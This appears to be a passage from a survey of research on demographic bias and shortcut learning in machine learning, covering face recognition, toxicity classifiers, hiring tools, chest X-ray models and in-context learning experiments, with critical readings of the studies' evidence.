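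In the newest results, face-recognition systems are much more accurate, but their error rates still differ by large ratios between groups. The table in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, covers false matches between people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST sets each threshold so that the algorithm wrongly matches 0.003% of pairs overall. The Federation of American Scientists calculates from this table that the ten best systems wrongly matched West Africans about 23 times as often as Eastern Europeans on average. The rate was 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. The most accurate system wrongly matched about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, which is 358 times its rate for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

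The last figure may be unreliable because it compares the extremes among 50 small groups, and a ratio of two noisy estimates is noisier than either one. Wrong names in the records would also make some correct matches look false, and such errors may be more common in photographs from some countries. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that the racial gap in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5.

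NIST names too few training images of a group as a possible cause of false positives, but the evidence conflicts. The Federation cites experiments in which balanced training data did not produce equal accuracy, and others in which more skewed data gave fairer results. It also found that the ratios between groups had shrunk in successive versions of some companies' software and grown in others'. Better accuracy therefore does not automatically close the relative gap, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether those that reduced the ratios changed their data or their methods.

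### Tests of British police software

British tests from 2025 come closer to isolating the software's effect, because testers ran the same photographs through different companies' algorithms. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the version of Cognitec's program that searches the Police National Database. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a reference collection of about 180,000 police images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women.

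With no threshold, the program ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The difficulty comes when the person is not in the collection, because the program should then return nobody. A threshold on the similarity score controls how readily it returns a match:

| Threshold | False positives: White | Asian | Black | Missed matches: White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
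| 0.7 | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.7% | 2.1% | 13.1% |

The false positive rate for Black people was about four times the White rate at a threshold of 0.7 and about 140 times at 0.8. At 0.9 the false positives disappeared, but the program missed more Black people than White or Asian people. A single ratio is therefore of little use in judging a system unless the threshold is also reported. Among Black people, the false positive rate at 0.8 was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men.

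The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that Idemia's program, a rival to Cognitec's, made no errors of either kind for any group on the same photographs over a wide range of thresholds. The photographs therefore contained enough information to tell everyone apart, so image quality alone cannot explain Cognitec's gap. The comparison does not show whether Idemia had better training data or a better design. The photographs were far clearer than most surveillance footage, on which either program might do worse. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, an official summary about software that scans live video, reports no statistically significant differences at two of the three thresholds considered.

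How the police use a program also affects who comes under suspicion. When the laboratory ran an equal number of searches for each group at a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% of the people whom the Cognitec program wrongly returned as the best match, and White men 4%. When it weighted the searches to match arrest figures, the shares became 9% and 29%. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* adds that there are newer versions, which the company says have much less bias. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

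### Identity words in toxic-comment classifiers

Websites use toxicity classifiers to find abusive comments. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Google showed how such a classifier can come to penalise harmless comments. Their training data were comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each marked as toxic or not by paid annotators. The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, because people often used it as an insult.

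The word "gay" is six times as common in toxic comments as in comments overall, so by Bayes' theorem a comment that contains it is six times as likely as average to be toxic. If a tenth of all comments are toxic, then 60% of comments containing "gay" are toxic. A classifier that relied on this word alone would mark every comment containing it as toxic, and would be wrong about the 40% that are harmless, which are the minority cell.

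The word "gay" remains useful for predicting toxicity because real classifiers recognise hostility, the core feature, imperfectly. A short, neutral sentence such as "I am a gay man" offers little other evidence, so the word can decide the score.

Dixon and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier by putting different identity words into the same sentence templates, some harmless and some abusive. The classifier gave some harmless sentences high toxicity scores when they contained words such as "gay". Because the researchers had written the test sentences themselves, doubtful labels could not explain the errors.

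They then added harmless Wikipedia passages containing the over-represented words and retrained the classifier. It separated harmless from abusive template sentences better, with almost no change in its general performance. A classifier trained with the same amount of randomly chosen article text did not improve. This comparison shows that the link between word and label in the training data caused at least part of the disparity, which is the fault of correlation between label and attribute. It is much stronger evidence about cause than an audit of a closed system can provide. However, the templates are simple, and real comments are more ambiguous.

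Researchers can look for the problem in real text using CivilComments, a larger collection of comments from news sites. Annotators marked whether each comment was toxic and which identities it mentioned. The version in WILDS, a set of benchmarks that Pang Wei Koh and colleagues published in 2021, has about 450,000 comments and covers eight identities, including Muslim, Christian, Black, White and LGBTQ. For each identity, researchers measure accuracy separately on the toxic and the harmless comments that mention it. A language model with standard training classified about 92% of all comments correctly, but only 56% in the group with the lowest accuracy.

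A good part of that gap comes from the rarity of the toxic label rather than from identity words. When Koh and colleagues gave toxic and harmless comments equal weight in training, without using the identities, worst-group accuracy rose by more than ten points.

### Dialect and the annotators' judgements

Biased labels can also make a classifier unfair. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues examined collections of tweets that annotators had labelled for hate or offensive language. Annotators had more often marked tweets as offensive when the wording resembled African American English. Classifiers trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in this dialect, or by people who identified as African American, than if they were other tweets.

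This pattern might have arisen because the tweets in the dialect really contained more offensive language, or because the annotators misread ordinary expressions. Sap and colleagues tested the second explanation by asking new annotators to judge tweets in the dialect. Some saw only the tweet, while others were also told which dialect it was probably in or asked to consider the writer's likely race. Annotators with this extra information were significantly less likely to call the same tweet offensive.

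Since the tweets did not change, the experiment shows that part of the original correlation came from the annotators. It does not show how large a part, because nobody knows the correct rate of offensive tweets. Some annotators may also have become reluctant to criticise a tweet once somebody had drawn attention to race. People who know the dialect could relabel the training tweets, and a classifier trained on the new labels would show how much of the disparity remained. (Later researchers have put similar questions about dialect to language models directly.)

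### Hiring recommendations from one vendor

The largest hiring study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), uses records of real applicants from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for other firms. The data cover 3.4 million people who sent 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants play online games that measure traits such as planning, trust and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a job, pymetrics uses at least 50 people who already do that job for the employer as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those above 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications score too low to be recommended. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections because a human is unlikely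 to look at them again.

The hiring audit measured adverse impact with the four-fifths rule, comparing each racial group with the most successful one, and counted a position as failing only if the difference was also statistically significant.

| Applicants | Recommended, all positions together | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
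|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |

Taken together, the positions pass the test easily, since the rate for Black applicants is 90% of the rate for White applicants. Failures appear only when positions are tested separately, because a job that favours a group can cancel out one that disfavours it in the combined figures. American guidelines apply the test to each job, so the separate figures are the relevant ones. For Black women, compared with the most successful combination of race and sex, 44% of applications went to positions that failed the test. The study may understate the problem, because only about 40% of applicants gave their race and it excludes positions where fewer than 30 did.

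Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, goes further than the paper. It describes the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications. It also concludes that the tools "increase racial bias", but the study did not measure how the same employers would have treated these applicants without the tools.

The way pymetrics chooses its training examples could produce such a disparity even if the model doesn't use race as an input. Suppose that 60% of White players and 40% of Black players click quickly in a game, and that clicking speed is irrelevant to the job. If 90% of a firm's employees are White and 10% are Black, 58% of them will be quick clickers. If the database has equal numbers of each group, 50% of the people in it will be. Quick clicking then helps the model distinguish employees from everyone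 else. A model that recommended only quick clickers would accept 60% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule.

In this example the label is correlated with race, and it is also a poor label, because being an employee is not the same as being good at the job. The study does not show that this happened. The company says it tries to remove bias from every model, and outside researchers it funded found that the seven models they inspected had constraints against adverse impact. Real differences between applicant pools are another possible explanation, since people choose where to apply and the Black and White applicants for one position may differ in experience or skill. The study had no independent measure of either.

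Deciding between these explanations would require the race and game results of the employees used to train each model, along with later evidence of how well the people it recommended did the job. Retraining the models on a different choice of employees would test the effect of the training data directly, but it would cover only one step in hiring. Disparities can also come from the aims of a ranking, its settings or the way staff use it, so *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, follows candidates through several stages of recruitment.

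### Systemic rejection

Bommasani and colleagues also studied what happens when one company screens applicants for many employers. They use the term "systemic rejection" for cases where an applicant gets no recommendation from any position they apply to. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. The second figure represents only about 20 people, because 522 applicants sent exactly ten applications.

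The study compares these rates with the rates expected if each position's decisions were independent. If every position had a 41.8% rejection rate, the probability of four independent rejections would be 0.418⁴, or about 3%. The study's baseline instead uses each position's actual rejection rate, and observed systemic rejection exceeded this baseline for every number of applications. One reason is that applicants can take the games only once every 330 days, so every model in that period uses the same results. In a few cases, different employers also used the same model.

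Applying for more jobs reduces the risk of systemic rejection, in which an applicant is turned down for every job. When pymetrics scored 939 applicants with 495 models, even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. In a more realistic simulation, in which people applied only to jobs that attracted similar applicants, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

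The study attributes the excess to the shared vendor, partly because it found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the earlier researchers made their invented applicants about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. Unrelated employers who all recognised a weak candidate would also all reject that person more often than if their decisions were independent. A better comparison would follow the same real applicants through the systems of different vendors.

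Systemic rejection also differs from unequal treatment of groups. A hiring model shared by several employers could reject the same people at all of them while recommending every racial group at the same rate.

### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

The evidence for the most famous case of a biased hiring tool is much weaker. In October 2018, Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported, citing five people familiar with the project, that Amazon had built an experimental program to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon had trained the program on résumés it received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the program did not rate applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

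The penalty that Amazon's hiring program gave the word "women's" suggests that the word was correlated with the label, meaning the outcome the program was learning to predict. The shortage of women in the data is often given as the explanation, but it would not by itself produce this penalty if the women who applied had succeeded as often as the men. Dastin's report does not say what the outcome was. If it was Amazon's past hiring decisions, the penalty could reflect prejudice in those decisions, differences in the applicants' experience, or both.

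The report does not show how many women lost a job because of the tool. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. Amazon changed the program to treat the known terms neutrally, but could not rule out that it would discriminate in other ways. The program also often recommended unqualified people, and the company disbanded the team by early 2017. The résumés, their outcomes and the program's scores would show which explanation is right, but Amazon has not published them.

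## Medical imaging studies of demographic shortcuts

Auditors of hiring and face-recognition software mostly had to infer the cause of a disparity from its pattern. Researchers in medical imaging have large public collections of scans labelled with each patient's age and sex, and sometimes race. They can train diagnostic models themselves, change the data or the training, and see whether the disparity changes.

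### The hospital shortcut

The best-known shortcut in medical imaging involves the hospital rather than the patient. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US research centre. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were of inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images from written reports also counted pneumonia when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

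A network that recognised the hospital could therefore score well without using any information from the lungs. AUC compares pairs of sick and healthy patients. In about 73% of these pairs, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH, so a rule that always ranked Mount Sinai patients higher would get those pairs right. It would also get half credit for pairs from the same hospital. Zech and colleagues found that this rule had an AUC of 0.861.

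A separate network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so cropping out the token would not have solved the problem.

The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images pooled from the two, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on the NIH's. Knowing which hospital an image came from does not help rank patients within that hospital. To test the effect of the skew, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients each, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only the division of cases between the hospitals changed. They also tested the networks on images from a third source,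 in Indiana.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both hospitals | AUC on images from Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more pneumonia rates differed between the hospitals, the better the networks did on images from those hospitals, but the advantage disappeared on images from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the skew led the networks to use the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia. How much this shortcut lowered accuracy in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia and the margins of error overlap.

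Disease rates also differ by age, sex and race, so a network that can recognise these attributes can reduce its training error by using them.

### Race detection and underdiagnosis

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that networks can recognise even a patient's race from a scan, which radiologists generally believe to be impossible. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from a different collection than the training images, and 0.81 on mammograms.

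Nobody knows which image features these networks use to detect race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. The networks still detected race after researchers had filtered the images so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. In most cases, one ninth of the image was enough. The result may not hold for every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that predictions of race from ultrasound videos of the heart were less accurate, did not carry over well between institutions, and seemed to come from other characteristics that differed between the groups.

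Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, looked for disparities in diagnosis. They trained networks on three collections of X-rays, separately and combined, totalling 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. One label, "no finding", meant that the records showed no disease. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of images with a recorded disease that the network labels "no finding".

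In MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 371,858 images from a Boston hospital, this rate was higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, but in the NIH collection the highest rates were for men and people over 80. The estimate for people over 80 is unreliable because the test set included few of them.

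The groups with more missed diagnoses generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that only selective underdiagnosis fits this pattern, because random mistakes would have raised both kinds of error. But the pattern does not show why a group was underdiagnosed. The network applied one threshold to everyone, so any group with lower risk scores would have more missed diagnoses and fewer false alarms. A group's scores could be lower because the network used group membership, or because the group's illnesses were milder or harder to see.

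Neither study shows that a diagnosis relies on race. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks specifically to find race, and a diagnostic network could contain the same information without using it. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a disparity but did not test whether race, or anything correlated with race, caused it. The experiments on the sex ratio in X-ray training sets showed that having too few images of a group can also cause a disparity. Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that they established no new disparities, but they also write that models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes", a claim their experiments do not support.

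Flawed labels could also make the measured disparity larger or smaller than the true one. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, point out that the test images came from a random split of the original collections, so they have the same biases as the training images. As in the hiring archive, a model that reproduced flawed labels exactly would appear to make no mistakes.

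### Shortcut testing

The main experiment in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* uses NIH X-rays, with age as the attribute and effusion, fluid around the lungs, as the diagnosis. It has four steps:

1. The researchers trained a network to detect effusion. To find out how much it encoded about age, they froze the network and trained a new last layer to predict age. The predictions were off by an average of 11.9 years. Guessing the average age for everyone would have been off by 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age was off by 6.4.
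2. They measured unfairness by how steeply the network's true positive rate and false positive rate changed with the patient's age.
3. They trained new networks to predict effusion and age together. In training, errors about age normally change the shared layers so that they encode age better. Multiplying these changes by a larger positive number strengthens the encoding, and multiplying them by a negative number weakens it. The researchers tried 25 multipliers with five training runs each, which gave 125 networks.
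4. They discarded networks with an AUC below 0.8 and checked whether those that encoded age more strongly were also more unfair, as they should be if they use age as a shortcut.

They then repeated the experiment on two altered training sets. For the biased set, they dropped some older patients without effusion and some younger patients with it. For the balanced set, they approximately matched the ages of patients with and without effusion.

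| Training data | Average age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between age encoding and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Balanced | close to zero | −0.12 (not significant) |

This experiment connects skewed data to a disparity through a shortcut. The researchers skewed the data so that age was correlated with the disease, and they varied how strongly the networks encoded age. Unfairness changed with the encoding only when the correlation was present. In the biased set, weakening the encoding roughly halved the unfairness and slightly lowered accuracy.

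The experiment also shows why how strongly a network encodes age is a poor measure of unfairness by itself. Some networks trained on balanced data and some trained on biased data encoded age about equally well, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Yet performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the networks trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on biased data.

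The researchers also found a race-related shortcut in networks that detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in CheXpert. The correlation between the encoding of race and unfairness was 0.47. Some of the altered networks were fairer than the original with no loss of accuracy.

A skin-disease model gave a different result. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients, and the model was much worse at recognising acne in older people. But the correlation between age encoding and unfairness was 0.18 and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07), so the researchers concluded that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of the disparity. This failure to detect a shortcut is weak evidence that there was none, because the correlation that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data was barely higher, at 0.22. The test also does not measure how much of a disparity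 a shortcut explains.

### Correction at the original hospital and at new ones

Removing a shortcut that causes a disparity should help, but the benefit may not last when the model is used at another hospital. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic labels, four demographic attributes and six training methods. With standard training, underdiagnosis rates differed by as much as 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100.

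Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. Yang and colleagues report correlations ranging from 0.59, for sex and collapsed lungs, to 0.82, for age and "no finding". These networks shared the same training data, so the result is consistent with shortcut testing, where encoding was a poor guide to unfairness across different training sets. But the correlations are weaker evidence about cause, because the networks differed in their training settings, which could have affected both the encoding and the gap.

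At the original hospital, models trained in the standard way missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest groups. Yang and colleagues could close this gap with little change in AUC, either by giving more weight to the group with the worst results or by training the network so that a second network could not predict the patient's group.

The improvement came with worse calibration. In a well-calibrated model, 30% of patients given a 30% risk have the disease, whatever their group. For the "no finding" label, networks with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups had larger gaps in calibration (a correlation of −0.85). They also had lower average precision, a measure of how well a model's highest-scoring cases match the label.

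Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five other collections. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate elsewhere, but the fairest in Boston were often not the fairest elsewhere. The correlation between fairness at the original and new hospitals was 0.98 for effusion and age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race. It was negative in five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, and weakly positive in three more.

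A network can become unfair when it is used in a new place, even if the network hasn't changed. One network trained at Stanford had almost the same underdiagnosis rate for men and women there, but in Boston the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

A developer usually has to choose a model before seeing data from the new hospital. Across 42 combinations of new collection, diagnosis and attribute, choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller gaps on average than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. This may be because some networks balanced their errors in a way that depended on Boston's mix of patients. The result is a useful guide, but the reported *p*-value, about 10<sup>−93</sup>, is far smaller than 42 cases could support, apparently because the test treated 1,000 resamples of them as separate data.

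### General-purpose medical models

Many developers now start with a foundation model, which someone else has trained on a very large image collection for many possible uses. These models also have disparities. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that, in MIMIC-CXR, underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points.

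In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) tested whether diagnoses based on six foundation models use age and sex. Three of the models work on retinal photographs and three on chest X-rays. Each turns an image into a list of numbers, from which a simple classifier predicts a disease. Sharma removed the patterns in those numbers that best separated patients by age and sex, then retrained the classifier. The classifier's AUC fell in all 12 combinations of model and diagnostic task, by up to 0.09.

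This loss could mean that the classifier had been using age because older patients in the data were more often ill. But glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc, the part of the retina where the nerve leaves the eye, so removing signs of age might also remove signs of glaucoma. To separate these explanations, Sharma paired each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age. Age and sex then no longer predicted the disease, so removing them should cause a loss only if it also removed signs of the disease. (In the smallest dataset, with only 79 pairs, Sharma matched patients on age alone.) The extra loss from removing age and sex almost disappeared, and Sharma concluded that all 12 original losses came from shortcuts.

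The conclusion is firmer for X-rays than for retinas. As a check, Sharma altered the numbers for eyes with glaucoma to resemble those of older eyes. In one retinal model, this raised the original loss from 0.022 to 0.081, but the extra loss after matching was only 0.004, which the test could not reliably distinguish from zero. The test could therefore have missed a substantial biological overlap. The same alteration in an X-ray model produced an extra loss of 0.010, compared with 0.0002 in the real data.

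Further training a foundation model can strengthen a shortcut with little change in accuracy. In the small glaucoma dataset, healthy people were younger than patients. Further training on it left the AUC of one retinal model almost unchanged, but the correlation between age and glaucoma score among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. Older people with healthy eyes would therefore be more likely to be wrongly flagged as having glaucoma. As in shortcut testing, how strongly a model encoded a demographic attribute was a poor guide to how much its predictions depended on that attribute. The model whose glaucoma predictions depended most on age and sex encoded less information about age than the other two models.

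In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) measured disparities in underdiagnosis, which Sharma did not, using classifiers built on three foundation models. Erasing demographic information that a linear classifier could read reduced the gaps between age groups. This suggests that the gaps depended partly on the erased information, although erasure can also remove signs of disease.

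### Whether a model should use demographic information

Doctors also take age and sex into account, because ignoring differences in risk between groups can make a diagnosis worse. Breast cancer, for example, is much more common in women, and melanoma in people with lighter skin. Shortcut testing therefore counts the use of an attribute as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving accuracy. Sharma's definition is stricter and covers any use of age that depends on older patients in the data being ill more often, even if older people everywhere have a higher risk of the disease.

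Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, argue that developers should not aim to remove all demographic information. If a network's internal representations have the same distribution in two groups, it must predict the disease equally often in both, which is demographic parity. When the true disease rates π<sub>0</sub> and π<sub>1</sub> differ, the groups' error rates *e*<sub>0</sub> and *e*<sub>1</sub> must satisfy

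$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

Making a model's representations alike across age groups limits its accuracy when disease rates differ. If 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have a disease, the error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 20 percentage points, however clear the images are. A less demanding approach makes the representations alike only among patients with the same diagnosis. This leads to equalized odds and avoids the bound, but it can hide real differences, such as more severe disease in one group.

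Parikh and colleagues tested both aims on CheXpert after removing half of the women with the disease, which widened the difference in disease rates between the sexes. The calibration gap in the table is the difference between the sexes in how far the average predicted risk was from the actual disease rate.

| Diagnosis | Training | AUC | Equalized odds difference | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
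| Fluid in the lungs | Standard | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| | Representations alike overall | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| | Representations alike within each diagnosis | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart | Standard | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| | Representations alike overall | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| | Representations alike within each diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

These results support only part of the argument. Removing information about sex worsened calibration, as the theory predicts, but it made error rates more equal and hardly affected AUC. Data without images provide stronger evidence of harm. In one such dataset, making the groups' representations alike overall raised the equalized odds difference from 0.05 to 0.31 and cut AUC from 0.90 to 0.71. The X-ray networks still encoded some information about sex, and Parikh and colleagues suggest that incomplete removal may explain why earlier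 studies found such methods helpful.

Even if a demographic correlation is medically real, relying on it can harm patients who do not fit the pattern, such as a man with breast cancer or a dark-skinned person with melanoma. A network may also give too much weight to age or sex and too little to direct signs of disease. Yang and colleagues suggest matching a model's reliance on an attribute to the attribute's true causal effect, but developers would need to know that effect. The effect may also differ between places, especially where an attribute stands in for something else, such as race for poverty.

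Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that underdiagnosis rates should be equal across groups even when disease rates differ, because a sick person whom the model labels healthy loses care regardless of how common the disease is in their group. This is a strong reason to compare error rates among sick patients, but it does not require a model to ignore demographics.

The case for using race is weaker than for age or sex. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category and note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. Some of the racial signal in X-rays may not come from patients' bodies. Parikh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by William Lotter, which found that the settings used to take chest X-rays influence the recognition of race, and that reducing that influence reduces underdiagnosis bias.

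## Prompt experiments with planted spurious features

Users can give a language model a new task without training it, by writing a few worked examples, called demonstrations, into the prompt. After eight film reviews that each end in "positive" or "negative", the model will usually complete a ninth with one of those two words. This method, called in-context learning, leaves the model's weights unchanged, so nothing the model picks up from the demonstrations lasts beyond the prompt.

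Cause and effect are easier to establish in prompt experiments than in medical imaging, because a researcher can give one model two prompts that differ only in how a feature correlates with the label. Any consistent difference between the answers is then an effect of the prompt.

Only part of the explanation for ordinary training applies to prompting. Like the hiring archive, the demonstrations in a prompt cannot determine the task, and the odds argument for following the more predictive feature still holds. But gradient starvation and the memorising of minority examples do not apply, because they depend on how weights change during training, and prompting changes no weights.

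Prompts are also much smaller than training sets. In Waterbirds, about 5% of the training images break the correlation between bird and background. A random sample of 16 training images has a 44% chance (0.95<sup>16</sup>) of containing no exceptions. Both features then predict the labels perfectly, and which one the model uses depends on tendencies it already has.

Those preferences come largely from pretraining on a very large text corpus. In their survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) call them "instinctive" shortcuts, as opposed to "acquired" ones that a model picks up from demonstrations. They cite a test in which GPT-4 had to decode messages whose letters had all been shifted by the same number of places in the alphabet. It scored at least 50% for the three most common shifts but below 3% for every other shift.

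### Ambiguous demonstrations

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured models' preferences between features by writing prompts in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one prompt, every review labelled 1 was a positive film review, and every review labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for either the reviewer's opinion or the subject. A positive restaurant review distinguishes the two rules, because it should get a 1 if the label means opinion and a 0 if it means subject.

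Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, eight for each label. The test set *D* had 1,200 examples on which the two features disagreed. If *f*(*x*) is the model's answer and *h*(*x*) is the answer that a feature implies, the score for that feature is

$$\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)]$$

which is the share of answers that follow the feature. The scores for the two features add up to 100%, and 50% means that the model shows no preference.

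Si and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3. The original, davinci, classified 56.1% of the film and restaurant reviews by opinion rather than subject. The later text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, did so for 92.4%. The researchers then added an instruction to say whether each review came from the film site IMDb or from Yelp, which covers restaurants and services. This raised the share that the later model classified by subject from 7.6% to 98.9%, but lowered the original model's share from 43.9% to 22.4%.

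They also tried three other ways to indicate the intended feature: using answer words that named it, adding an explanation to each demonstration, and changing half of the demonstrations so that only this feature fitted. The table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed the intended feature instead of the reviewer's opinion.

| Intended feature | No help | Instruction | Answer words | Explanations | Changed demonstrations |
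|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 7.6% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 73.6% | 99.3% |
| Length of the review | 1.4% | 18.9% | 72.3% | 57.4% | 23.9% |
| Words in capitals | 1.6% | 38.3% | 12.8% | 44.0% | 43.8% |
| Final punctuation mark | 0.9% | about 15% | 3.4% | 49.5% | 2.0% |

The low figures for punctuation may reflect the model's difficulty in recognising that feature rather than a strong preference for opinion. Si and colleagues explain similar failures with word overlap between two sentences in the same way.

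Their tests on online comments bear more directly on fairness. In one set of prompts, every comment labelled 1 was toxic and mentioned Muslims, and every comment labelled 0 was harmless and mentioned Christians or Jews. With only these examples, text-davinci-002 gave the answer that matched religion for 58.0% of the test comments. When the researchers told it to judge toxicity, the share was still 43.5%.

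The apparent discrimination could be guessing, since a model that guessed would score 50%. Showing that religion affected the answers would require another prompt with the same instruction, but with religion unrelated to the labels. Si and colleagues found no strong preference for either feature in these comments, and they warn against drawing general conclusions about protected groups from the result.

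### When following the other feature is a mistake

If a prompt fits sorting by subject as well as it fits the intended rule, a model that sorts reviews by subject has made no error. The prompt leaves the task ambiguous, so neither feature counts as spurious. Sorting by subject becomes a mistake only when something else establishes which rule applies, such as an instruction, answer words that indicate the task, or demonstrations that fit only the intended rule.

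The question itself can also be ambiguous. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, describes a loosely worded Russian question about how crows reproduce. With no demonstrations, the model gave the number of eggs in a clutch. After one unrelated demonstration, a question about the year of Pushkin's birth, it gave the breeding season. After two demonstrations, it gave the incubation time, as the researchers had intended. Such instability is a nuisance, but the demonstrations contained no spurious feature, and each answer fit one reading of the question.

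*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) offers a test for shortcuts on questions with a settled answer. A model has taken a shortcut if it answers correctly with a hint but incorrectly once the hint is removed. The test does not work when the demonstrations define what the labels mean, because removing them also removes the task. In that case, a better comparison uses demonstrations that rule out the other reading of the labels.

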